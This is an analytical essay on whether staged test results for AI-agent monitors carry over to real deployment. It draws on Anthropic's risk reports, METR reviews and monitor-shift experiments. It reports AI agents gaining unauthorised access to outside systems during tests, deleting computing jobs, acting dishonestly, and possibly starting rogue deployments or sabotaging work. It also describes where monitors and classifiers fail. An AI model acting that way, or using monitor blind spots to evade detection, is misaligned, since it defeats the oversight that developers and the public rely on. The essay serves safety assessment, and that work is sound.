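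Flags also go through a second stage, which discards about 95% of those from the prompt-and-reply monitor and summarises the most worrying of the rest for researchers, who read around 50 transcripts a week. Anthropic tested this stage by adding five staged transcripts to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. If the second stage does equally well on other flagged cases, and the first stage flags 87% of harmful transcripts in monitored sessions, then about 70% of those transcripts (0.87 × 0.80) reach a person. The whole process then misses 30%, more than twice the 13% missed by the first stage alone. The 30% estimate is only loosely supported, because one miss in five tests is compatible with a second-stage miss rate of up to 66%.

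The process also brought several of the most important dangerous actions during the model's deployment to researchers' attention, along with cases of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. It flagged two incidents in which the model inadvertently deleted many computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher. Because these cases come from real use, developers don't have to argue that the evidence transfers from tests to deployment, but the cases don't provide a miss rate, since nobody knows how many other incidents occurred.

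Anthropic concluded that the monitoring would probably produce evidence of flagrant misconduct by agents inside the company for most of the dangers it considered. It expected the results to carry over mainly because Mythos Preview did not appear to know the monitoring's weak points, had no feedback from the monitors to learn from, and had limited ability to act covertly. Anthropic acknowledged that the catch rate would be very low if a model knew certain strategies, and that the monitoring relied partly on secrecy. Its conclusion is therefore about a model without inside information. It expected somewhat weaker protection if a skilled human adversary had planted the misalignment.

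Monitoring did not cover all of Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic thought the gaps probably amounted to a fixed reduction in the share of misconduct caught. For example, if monitoring covers 80% of sessions and catches 70% of the misconduct in them, it catches 56% overall. This is right only if agents misbehave equally often in monitored and unmonitored sessions. An unfamiliar tool might provoke misconduct before monitoring covers it, which would make the reduction larger than the share of sessions left out.

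Anthropic discussed distribution shift most explicitly for a different safeguard, its alignment audit, in which people and AI systems examine a model for bad tendencies before release. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to misbehave under particular conditions. The auditors missed the harmful behaviour, but the monitoring detected it. Anthropic concluded that an audit may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the audit and in trial use, and that new internal tools could bring out such behaviour. The same applies to a monitor, because its test cases also come from a limited set of situations. For the monitors, though, Anthropic noted only that it had not extensively tested whether some kinds of user input would make misconduct harder to catch.

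Anthropic gave less weight to one kind of transfer evidence, the similarity between successive models, because the step in ability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between earlier releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review that preceded wider internal deployment.

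In the April assessment, Anthropic also roughly grades how much monitoring contributes. It lists six ways a model could prepare the ground for serious harm and rates each safeguard against each of them. It rates monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection against two, targeted sabotage of safety research and hidden weaknesses in code. It rates them as weak against the other four, which include copying the model out of the company and deliberate underperformance.

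These grades are more cautious than a table full of figures above 85% might suggest, but for several reasons. Monitoring after the fact does little against an irreversible action, however accurate the monitor is, and deliberate underperformance can look like ordinary error. So a reader can't tell how much Anthropic lowered the grades because the test cases were staged. Anthropic still rated overall misalignment risk "very low", though higher than for previous models.

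### The claim that a model would try more than once

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes the argument about repeated attempts more explicit. It concerns sabotage that staff could still reverse, by agents working inside the company. It leaves out slow, deliberate underperformance, and it applies to misalignment that is either already known or appears only in certain contexts. For such cases Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is likely to be prevented, in four steps:

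1. A model that attempted harm would probably do so several times.
2. Many of the attempts would take place where monitoring is running.
3. The monitoring would probably detect at least one of them.
4. Once staff knew of one, they would probably prevent the catastrophe.

Each step's probability is conditional on the previous steps holding, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the four. If each step is "likely" in the sense of 85%, the product is only 52%. For the product to reach 81%, each step must have a probability of about 95%. The product is only a lower limit on the chance that harm is prevented, because a monitor can also catch a single attempt.

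Staged monitor tests provide evidence only about the third step. Anthropic had given a calculation for the first step in April. Suppose a model decides independently at each of n opportunities whether to attack, and attacks with probability p each time. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n−1), which is highest when p = 1/n. For large n, that maximum is about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that the model never attacks or attacks at least twice.

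This arithmetic is correct, but the 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack. The chance of two or more attacks is 26%, and the chance of at least one is also 63%, so about 42% of models that attack once would attack again. The calculation shows only that the chance of exactly one attack is below one half, but step 1 requires a second attack to be likely given a first. Anthropic therefore has to rely on its other point, that a model is unlikely to tune its rate of attack so finely, and also assume that any error is towards attacking too often. A model that attacked less often would be less likely to attack again after a first attack, although it would also be less likely to attack at all.

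The kind of misalignment matters for steps 2 and 3. If a model misbehaves only in certain contexts, its attempts will be concentrated there. If the monitor handles such a context badly, it is little more likely to catch one of several attempts than a single attempt, because of the shared blind spots described earlier. Tests on staged transcripts from other settings can't show whether this is so. Anthropic is noticeably less confident about severe misalignment that is both unknown and present everywhere, calling prevention only "somewhat likely".

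The August assessment lists four main limitations. Models may be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and misalignment in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four concern the model, and Anthropic covers the limitations of its monitoring separately in an appendix. But monitors would also catch a model less often if it were better at acting covertly, so the first limitation also casts doubt on whether the monitor test results transfer.

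### Why the rating rose

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then began to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's incident also made Anthropic less sure of its conclusions from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

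Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the initial scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan missed the fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts that belonged in that group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search picked out. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

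In all four incidents, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The first scan missed the January incident because it did not cover the relevant transcripts, and a miss rate measured on the transcripts it did cover would not have revealed this. The wider search then recognised all four known incidents. That is reassuring about its basic operation, but four successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and Anthropic already knew about these four.

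A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, concluded more harshly that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by the time of the letter dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, and the company started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had stated in April that its offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, so the incidents did not contradict the monitoring claim as worded, but they did show that it left out an area where real harm could happen. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents by 31 August.

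The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that a separate classifier gap, in the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and that the company then retroactively revised its risk rating for that category. Tests of a classifier's accuracy do not show whether it was running on all the traffic, so a safety case also needs evidence that the monitor was running wherever the case relies on it.

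### What one real incident should change

When Anthropic later ran its offline monitoring on a real incident, the monitoring flagged about 1% of the actions. An incident can consist of hundreds of actions, many harmless in themselves, and a single flag could be enough to alert a researcher, so this result doesn't mean that the monitoring would have missed 99% of incidents. In an incident with 500 actions, 1% would be five flags.

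The figure is still worrying, because the monitors had flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic in April. If the versions and counting units are comparable, the incident produced flags at about the same rate as normal work. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, a flag would then be about equally probable with or without an incident, so it would carry almost no information. The five flags would also be mixed in with all the false alarms, and the second stage discards most flags.

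How far this should lower confidence in the staged results can be worked out roughly. Suppose an assessor had a 20% doubt that the staged results transfer to real misconduct. If they do transfer, the chance of such a weak response to a real incident is perhaps 13%, the miss rate on MonitorBench Hard. If they don't, it might be 60%. After the incident, the doubt becomes

0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.13) ≈ 54%.

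A single incident can have such a large effect because the staged results, however numerous, were not direct evidence about real incidents. All the actions in the incident share a setting, so they count as one test rather than hundreds, but that test is one of very few from the deployment distribution.

A search for internet access found the incidents, and Anthropic's monitoring had not been running on most evaluations. The incident was therefore not selected for having escaped the monitor, which makes it a fairer test. If Anthropic had learned only of incidents its monitoring missed, those misses would be weak evidence about the monitor, because the count would exclude the incidents it caught.

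One could reply that the incident differed in kind from the staged cases. Most staged cases show a model pursuing a hidden harmful goal, whereas the real models openly pursued their assigned task and were wrong, or careless, about whether their surroundings were real. A monitor built to detect scheming might still detect it well even if it does badly on recklessness. On this view, the assessor should assume that the monitor misses all reckless intrusions and leave the other estimates unchanged. If such intrusions made up a fifth of serious misconduct, the first stage's miss rate would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.13, or about 30%.

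This reply has some merit, and a safety case should report miss rates separately for reckless behaviour and covert sabotage. But almost any failure can be put in its own category after the fact. The reply would be stronger if Anthropic had stated in advance that its rates did not apply to reckless behaviour. Instead, in April it included seven real transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour in its evidence that the catch rate was probably high. It seems reasonable to apply roughly the 54% to similar incidents, and to increase doubt about covert sabotage by a smaller but still noticeable amount. The incident showed that the staged sets left out an important kind of case, and they may have left out others.

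### What outsiders can check

People outside the company can question this reasoning but can rarely check the figures. For its March reviews, METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report (METR, 2026) and also used other nonpublic evidence and its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete (METR, 2026). A METR employee later spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's offline monitoring and found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None of the new weaknesses was as serious as those Anthropic already knew about.

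METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had a narrower basis. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review based only on a report can find a missing premise or a conclusion that doesn't follow, but reviewers would have to read the test transcripts to establish whether they resembled real misconduct. A safety case that cites an outside review to support a miss rate should therefore state whether the reviewers saw the transcripts.

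METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about their use. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. URIBurner's summary of the findings, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), adds that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust, and that the monitors' catch rate was over 80% in artificial scenarios.

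METR considered a rogue deployment plausible even though monitors caught most staged misconduct. These findings are compatible because, even before any discount, a catch rate of 80% leaves one attempt in five undetected. The rate should also be discounted because the tests used "artificial scenarios". METR left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so its findings don't support a claim about those.

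The developers' own publications are hard to compare because they measure different things. The results that Kramár and colleagues published for Google's Gemini probes show how much accuracy falls on long prompts. But those results cover people's requests for help with cyberattacks, and the miss rate on such requests is little evidence of how often a monitor would miss an agent sabotaging its developer. The Google DeepMind safety case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed relied on tests of the model's abilities rather than on a monitor's accuracy, as did Anthropic's 2025 pilot.

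OpenAI's July disclosure concerns an actual incident. It is strong evidence that such incidents can happen, but one known incident doesn't give a miss rate without the total number of incidents. Ranking developers by their published figures would mean little and could penalise a company for reporting its failures. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found in June 2026 that outsiders cannot judge from public reporting how effective monitoring is. For a transfer argument, the most useful additions to these reports would be the number of independent cases in each test, who or what produced those cases, and the results for the whole process up to the point where a person acts.

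### A published claim, rewritten

Anthropic wrote in April that, for most of the dangers it considered, its monitoring "would likely produce evidence of egregious activities" by agents inside the company. This is a conclusion about real misconduct, but the evidence for it comes mostly from staged transcripts. The claim also omits how many times the model would have to misbehave to produce that evidence. The following version makes both points explicit. The 87% and the four in five are Anthropic's results, while the coverage figure and the amount of doubt are illustrative.

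1. The monitor flagged 87% of cases in a hard staged benchmark, and the second stage passed on four of five staged transcripts. On these figures, about 70% of harmful transcripts in monitored sessions reach a researcher.
2. Monitoring covers at least half of the sessions in which an agent might misbehave, so each attempt has at least a 35% chance of reaching a researcher.
3. These rates carry over to real misconduct, because the model doesn't know the monitoring's weak points, gets no feedback from it, and hides its actions no better than the staged cases do.
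4. There is a 20% doubt about line 3. If it is false, the monitoring may detect nothing.
5. If line 3 is true, the attempts are detected or missed independently of one another.
6. Therefore, if a model makes ten attempts, there is at least a 79% chance that one or more will reach a researcher. The claim covers only harm that staff can still reverse at that point, and only models without inside information about the monitoring.

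The last figure comes from 0.8 × (1 − 0.65^10). Line 4 applies the same worst-case reasoning as the x + y − xy bound, but to a series of attempts, because a failure of transfer would affect them all together. The table shows how the result varies with the number of attempts and the doubt.

| Attempts | 10% doubt | 20% doubt | 50% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 28% | 18% |
| 3 | 65% | 58% | 36% |
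| 10 | 89% | 79% | 49% |

With a 20% doubt, detection can fairly be called "likely" over ten attempts, and just barely over three. For a single attempt, the word is wrong in every column. With a 50% doubt, close to the 54% calculated for incidents like the real one, the guaranteed chance of detection stays below one half however often the model tries. More staged transcripts of the same kind would improve line 1 but would not raise the 50% ceiling, so a developer who wanted to keep the word "likely" would need new evidence for line 3.

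## Evidence that restores credit, and when it expires

New evidence for transfer has to come from deployment itself or from harmful cases unlike those the developer had in mind when building the monitor. Some of it is quick to collect, such as a trial run on live traffic, and some would take reviewers decades. All of it loses value as the model, the monitor and the users change.

### Held-out families of harmful cases

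A family is a group of harmful cases that share a method or origin, such as instructions hidden in emails. Fomin's experiment showed how much accuracy can fall on a source left out of training. A developer can also quantify such results by counting each family, rather than each transcript, as one test.

Suppose a developer keeps 19 families out of all training and tuning, and the monitor's worst miss rate on any of them is 25%. If the next family to appear in deployment is exchangeable with these 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking by miss rate, so the chance that it is worse than all the others is at most 5%. Treating that as the probability for this particular set, and assuming that the monitor misses everything in a family that is worse, the expected miss rate on a new family is at most

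0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 29%.

If new families make up a tenth of harmful use and the monitor misses 1% of the rest, the overall miss rate is at most about 3.8%. Without the held-out results, the developer would have to assume that the monitor misses every case from a new family, which would raise the overall miss rate to 10.9%. More transcripts from the same 19 families would give a more precise estimate of the highest miss rate among them, 25%, but would not change the 5% chance that a new family's miss rate is higher. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 99 families.

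The developer can easily spoil evidence from a held-out family. Once engineers adjust the monitor after seeing its results on that family, the family is effectively training data. Results on held-out families also justify little credit against an adversary looking for a gap, since the next family may be new precisely because it gets past existing monitors.

### Real incidents

In a back-test, the developer runs the monitor on records of a past incident to see whether it would have raised an alarm. The cases come from the deployment distribution Q, but the developer should use a version of the monitor that predates the incident and count only incidents discovered without the monitor, for instance through server logs or a complaint.

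Such incidents are few. If the monitor flags six out of eight, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 60% at 95% confidence, which is too high to support most safety claims. Back-tests are more useful for adjusting confidence in the staged results than for bounding the miss rate directly. In the earlier calculation about Anthropic's incident, one weak response raised a 20% doubt about transfer to 54%. On the same assumptions, a clear alarm on one real incident would lower the doubt from 20% to about 10%, and alarms on three would lower it to 2.4%, so one weak response offsets roughly two clear alarms. These updates require the incidents to be independent, and they exclude any harm that nobody noticed.

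### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a monitor processes live traffic but its flags trigger no action. This lets the developer directly measure the false alarm rate in use and the reviewers' workload. If false alarms are ten times as common as in the test, the developer will probably raise the threshold and then have to measure the miss rate again.

A trial run can also expose faults in the software around the monitor. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that monitors built on reasoning models can fail without an error message. The model uses up its token allowance on hidden reasoning and returns an empty reply, which the software records as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts.

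Ordinary traffic may not reveal this fault. To give a valid score half the time, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. With a limit between the two, most harmless prompts would get valid scores while most of the attacked ones would get none. Leong's comparison doesn't separate the effect of harmfulness from that of prompt length or the attack string. Whatever the cause, the developer can count all empty replies as failures and check how often they occur on attacks as well as on normal prompts.

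Shadow mode can't supply a miss rate, because nobody knows which unflagged cases are harmful. Running a second monitor alongside the first can at least identify possible misses by showing where the two disagree. Leong used an automated search to find strings of text that made a small classifier, DeBERTa, score harmful prompts as safe. Of 49 attacked prompts with safe scores, disagreement with Meta's Llama Guard exposed 37, and disagreement with the best second monitor exposed 46. These attacks targeted only one monitor. In a separate test, an attacker with access to the internals of two versions of a larger DeBERTa model got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

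### Auditing unflagged traffic

Companies that monitor their own AI agents after the fact usually have people check what the monitors flag, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. In an audit, people also check a random sample of what the monitors did not flag. An audit is the only one of these methods that looks directly for misses in deployment without relying on a second monitor or on somebody noticing the harm.

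Suppose reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find none harmful. By the 3/n rule, harmful transcripts make up at most 1 in 10,000 of the unflagged traffic, at 95% confidence. If there are 10 million unflagged transcripts, up to 1,000 could still be harmful. The resulting limit on the miss rate depends on how many harmful transcripts the monitor flagged.

| Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmful transcripts possibly missed | Highest miss rate |
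|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 83% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 98% |

The audit is evidence of a low miss rate only where harm is common. If the harm is rare, such as sabotage by an AI agent, the developer would get almost the same audit result whether the monitor caught nearly all of it or almost none.

Increasing the sample size helps slowly. If the monitor flagged 200 harmful transcripts, reviewers could show that it misses at most 10% only by ruling out 23 or more missed cases among the 10 million. They would need to read about 1.2 million transcripts and find no harmful ones. At two minutes each, that would take about 40,000 hours, or 20 person-years. To show a miss rate of at most 1%, they would have to rule out three or more missed cases, which means reading 63% of the unflagged traffic.

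All these figures assume that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. If they recognise only half of the harmful transcripts, the 1,000 possible misses become 2,000. An AI reviewer could read far more than people can, but the safety case would then need a transfer argument for the reviewer's miss rate, and the reviewer may miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor.

Reviewers can find more misses per hour by concentrating on transcripts that scored just below the alarm threshold. Suppose they read 15,000 of the 100,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores (the top 1%) and 15,000 of the other 9.9 million, and find no harm in either sample. At most about 20 harmful transcripts remain in the top 1%, but there could be nearly 2,000 in the rest. Concentrating on high scores therefore works well for catching ordinary near misses but poorly for catching harmful transcripts that scored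 far below the threshold, and unfamiliar attacks can easily score that low.

An audit is still worthwhile if the safety claim concerns the amount of harm rather than the miss rate. A limit of 1,000 missed transcripts in 10 million may be enough for the safety case if each contains a rude reply or a small leak of information, but it is far too high if a single one could lead to a catastrophe.

### What a clean operating record adds

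An assessor can also update on months of use without a known failure. The assessor who is 90% confident that the miss rate in use is at most 1% must accept an expected miss rate of up to 10.9%. If the monitor then meets ten real harmful cases, independent and typical of use, and catches them all, that bound falls to 1.4%. It falls because a monitor that misses everything could not have caught those cases, so the worst belief still compatible with the record puts the remaining doubt on a miss rate of about 10%. After 100 such cases, all caught, the bound is just over 1%.

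Ten real harmful cases can do what thousands of staged ones could not, because they are evidence about whether the monitor's performance transfers to deployment. But they are hard to get, and days or conversations without harmful attempts don't count. If nobody attempted anything harmful in a year, the monitor wasn't tested and the bound is still 10.9%. If ten harmful cases did occur but only one miss in ten would ever be discovered, a record with no known misses lowers the bound only to 4.7%, and the developer would also have to know that the ten cases had occurred.

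A clean record justifies even less credit when the events are rare. Six months without a serious incident rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above six a year. Supporting a rate below one a century by the same method would take 300 years of unchanged operation. And if an adversary is waiting for a better opportunity, such as access to more valuable systems, a quiet period is equally likely whether or not the monitor would catch the eventual attack. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the record should not change our confidence that the monitor would catch it.

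When a monitor misses something, its developer will usually retrain it and may want to start a fresh record. Salako and Muhammad recount Littlewood and Wright's result that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. They also show that some assessors can then never recover the confidence they need. Suppose an assessor can defend no more precise claim than that a good but imperfect monitor misses between almost none and 1% of cases. After one miss, the guaranteed probability that the monitor will catch the next ten cases can't rise above 0.99^10, or about 90%, however many successes follow. To do better, the assessor needs evidence for a limit tighter than 1%, which the operating record can't provide.

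### Detecting a shift while the monitor runs

Developers can check whether live traffic still resembles the traffic they calibrated the monitor on. Leong tested a method that does this without labels. It compares the monitor's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of reference scores, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold chosen from streams without a shift.

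The experiment had 800 configurations: four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and twenty random repetitions of each combination. Each stream consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. In 694 configurations, the detector raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. In the other 106, the detector raised an alarm before the shift began, on the matching stream, or both. Every shifted stream eventually triggered an alarm, so these failures were false alarms rather than missed shifts.

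That is a good result, but the change was dramatic. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so the detector was responding to a sudden increase in suspicious text. Leong points out that the experiment measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. In one of the five conditions, the software cut long prompts to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless padding in two thirds of them.

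Harmful use rarely makes up a large share of traffic. In a simulation where shifted prompts arrived at a steady rate, they had to make up about 20% of traffic before the detector raised an alarm in 80% of streams. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, only one in 1,000 windows of 100 scores contains any harm. Methods that accumulate small deviations over time detected a 4% share in simulation, after about 930 prompts. When Leong tried one of these methods, CUSUM, on more varied harmless traffic, its false alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and hardly changed in another. These conflicting results remain unexplained.

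Successful attacks are even harder to detect this way. Leong streamed 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa and looked for a change in DeBERTa's scores. The change detector failed in 38 of 40 trials. Successful attacks get scores similar to those of harmless prompts, so the distribution of scores barely changes.

Varied harmless traffic causes the opposite problem, false alarms. When Leong mixed code, creative writing and long conversations into the harmless prompts, the detector's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A developer should therefore calibrate a shift detector on live traffic, which is easy to do during a shadow trial.

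After an alarm, the monitor needs recalibrating. Leong tried a simplified version of weighted conformal prediction, estimating density ratios with a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, the density-ratio estimate failed without warning. Their internal representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the separating classifier could tell old from new perfectly. It gave every calibration example almost no chance of being new, so all the weights hit the lower limit and became equal. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which looks perfect but means that no reweighting took place.

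The method was meant to include the correct label in its set of allowed labels for 90% of cases. On paraphrased requests, Llama Guard's figure fell from 89% to 17.5%, and recalibration added only 1.5 percentage points. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions fixed the problem for two classifiers on published jailbreaks, raising Llama Guard's figure from 55.5% to 88.5%, but the collapse returned with 128 dimensions. The calibration examples were all harmless and the later ones all harmful, so these results don't test the theory under the conditions it assumes. But they show that automatic recalibration can fail while appearing to work, so a safety case that relies on it needs labelled cases from after the shift to check the outcome.

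An alarm from a shift detector is a good reason to suspend credit until someone has investigated. The absence of an alarm restores very little credit, because the shifts that matter most for a safety case are often too small or too well disguised to trigger one.

### When a validation expires

A miss rate applies to a particular monitor, model and set of uses. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests retesting models after significant updates, fine-tuning for a specialised field, longer context windows or new tools such as web search, and when outside advances let users get new abilities from a model. This advice is about testing what models can do, but the same events can invalidate tests of a monitor, though some of the evidence usually remains valid.

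| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the monitored model | Probe results, and any estimate of how well the model hides its actions | Text monitors' results on users' requests |
| New prompt, threshold or base model for the monitor | Both error rates | The test cases, if nobody tuned the monitor on them |
| New tool or longer sessions | Claims about any session that uses them | Results for sessions within the old limits |
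| New group of users | The assumed mix of cases | Miss rates for each narrow kind of case |
| Published attack on the monitor | Claims about adversaries who can copy it | Average rates for harm that nobody is trying to hide |

Safety engineers have looked for ways to avoid repeating the whole assessment after each change. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose keeping the unaffected parts of a safety case and reassessing the rest. They use "transfer" to mean carrying assurance over from an old version of a component to a new one.

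Their process begins while engineers are writing the safety case. The engineers build a check for each assumption whose failure would undermine the argument. If the safety case for a speech recogniser states that its training data came from adults, the system needs a way to detect a child's voice. A road-sign classifier that works less well in fog could have a moisture sensor. When a check fails, people assess the effect on the safety case and record their reasoning. They may retrain the component and repeat the affected parts of the assessment, or they may leave the component as it is and restrict how the system operates.

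Developers could apply this to a monitor. A safety case that assumes sessions of at most 200,000 tokens can include a token counter, and one that assumes a fixed list of tools can include a check that blocks or reports any other. Some of the most important assumptions have no such check, for example that an AI agent doesn't know the monitor's weak points. Partial reassessment also requires knowing which parts a change has affected. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that even small changes to training data can have unpredictable effects on a model, so after retraining a monitor, the developer should assume all its error rates have changed.

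A dynamic safety case goes further because it is updated throughout the system's operation. Picardi and colleagues note that earlier work had called for this without showing how to do it for machine learning components. Their proposal was still a concept, with open problems in detecting shifts in complex inputs. For an AI developer, a practical minimum would be to label each monitor result with the versions, threshold, tools and session lengths for which it holds, and to withdraw the result automatically when any of these changes.

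Some changes will escape every check, so a result also needs an expiry date. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an unnoticed change breaks the transfer argument. An initial 10% chance that the argument is wrong then grows to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95^6, or 34%, after six months. If the safety case can tolerate an expected miss rate of 20%, the measured rate is 1%, and we assume the monitor misses everything once the argument fails, the evidence expires after about two months. The 5% is a judgement, but stating it lets reviewers dispute the date.

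Developers can renew evidence more easily if they can generate new test cases on demand. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for covert misbehaviour, wants labelled transcripts from sources that developers can easily refresh as the monitored agents change. It favours tasks where misbehaviour is certain to be present, such as a main task with a harmful side task. New transcripts from such tasks reflect the agent's current style and abilities, although they are still staged.

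There is now evidence that old results are likely to be too optimistic. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release tests of leading models that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), an AISI study from May based partly on 25 expert interviews, had predicted such a decline.

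OpenAI expects the same for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Stronger base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It also describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

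A developer who reuses last year's miss rate for a new model should therefore expect it to be too low, particularly if the monitor reads the model's reasoning. These findings weaken a natural argument for transfer, that successive models are similar, even when the new model seems to behave much like the old one.

### Evaluators inside the developer

Outsiders can rarely check whether held-out families stayed out of training, or whether a monitor was running where the safety case assumes it was. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that such evaluators try to verify or falsify each of the developer's safety claims.

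monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply this to the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, with six claims for evaluators to test. One is that monitors cover all internal uses. Another is that they would detect a rogue deployment if it occurred, and a third is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which matters because developers often build them from their own internal models. The proposal deals with whether anyone would notice and disclose an agent's subversion of a monitor, and leaves aside sandboxes and other ways to contain the damage.

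Evaluators with inside access could settle the coverage claim largely by comparing records of where agents run with records of where monitors run. That would have helped where Anthropic's safeguards missed incidents or traffic because they were not running on them. The detection claim is harder to settle because inside access gives evaluators real transcripts but no real rogue deployments, so they too must stage cases and argue that the results transfer. They can strengthen that argument by writing families of cases that the monitor's builders have never seen, adding them to live traffic unannounced, and reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts themselves.

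Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a first trial, now under way, in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert their oversight during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts could be detected. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge what a favourable finding covers.

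A single four-month assessment would also go out of date. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with internal agent monitoring among the first subjects and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Whether a quarter is short enough depends on how quickly things change. At the 5% monthly rate assumed above, a 10% doubt grows to about 23% in three months, so a safety case that allows a 20% expected miss rate would need its monitor evidence renewed in less than three months.
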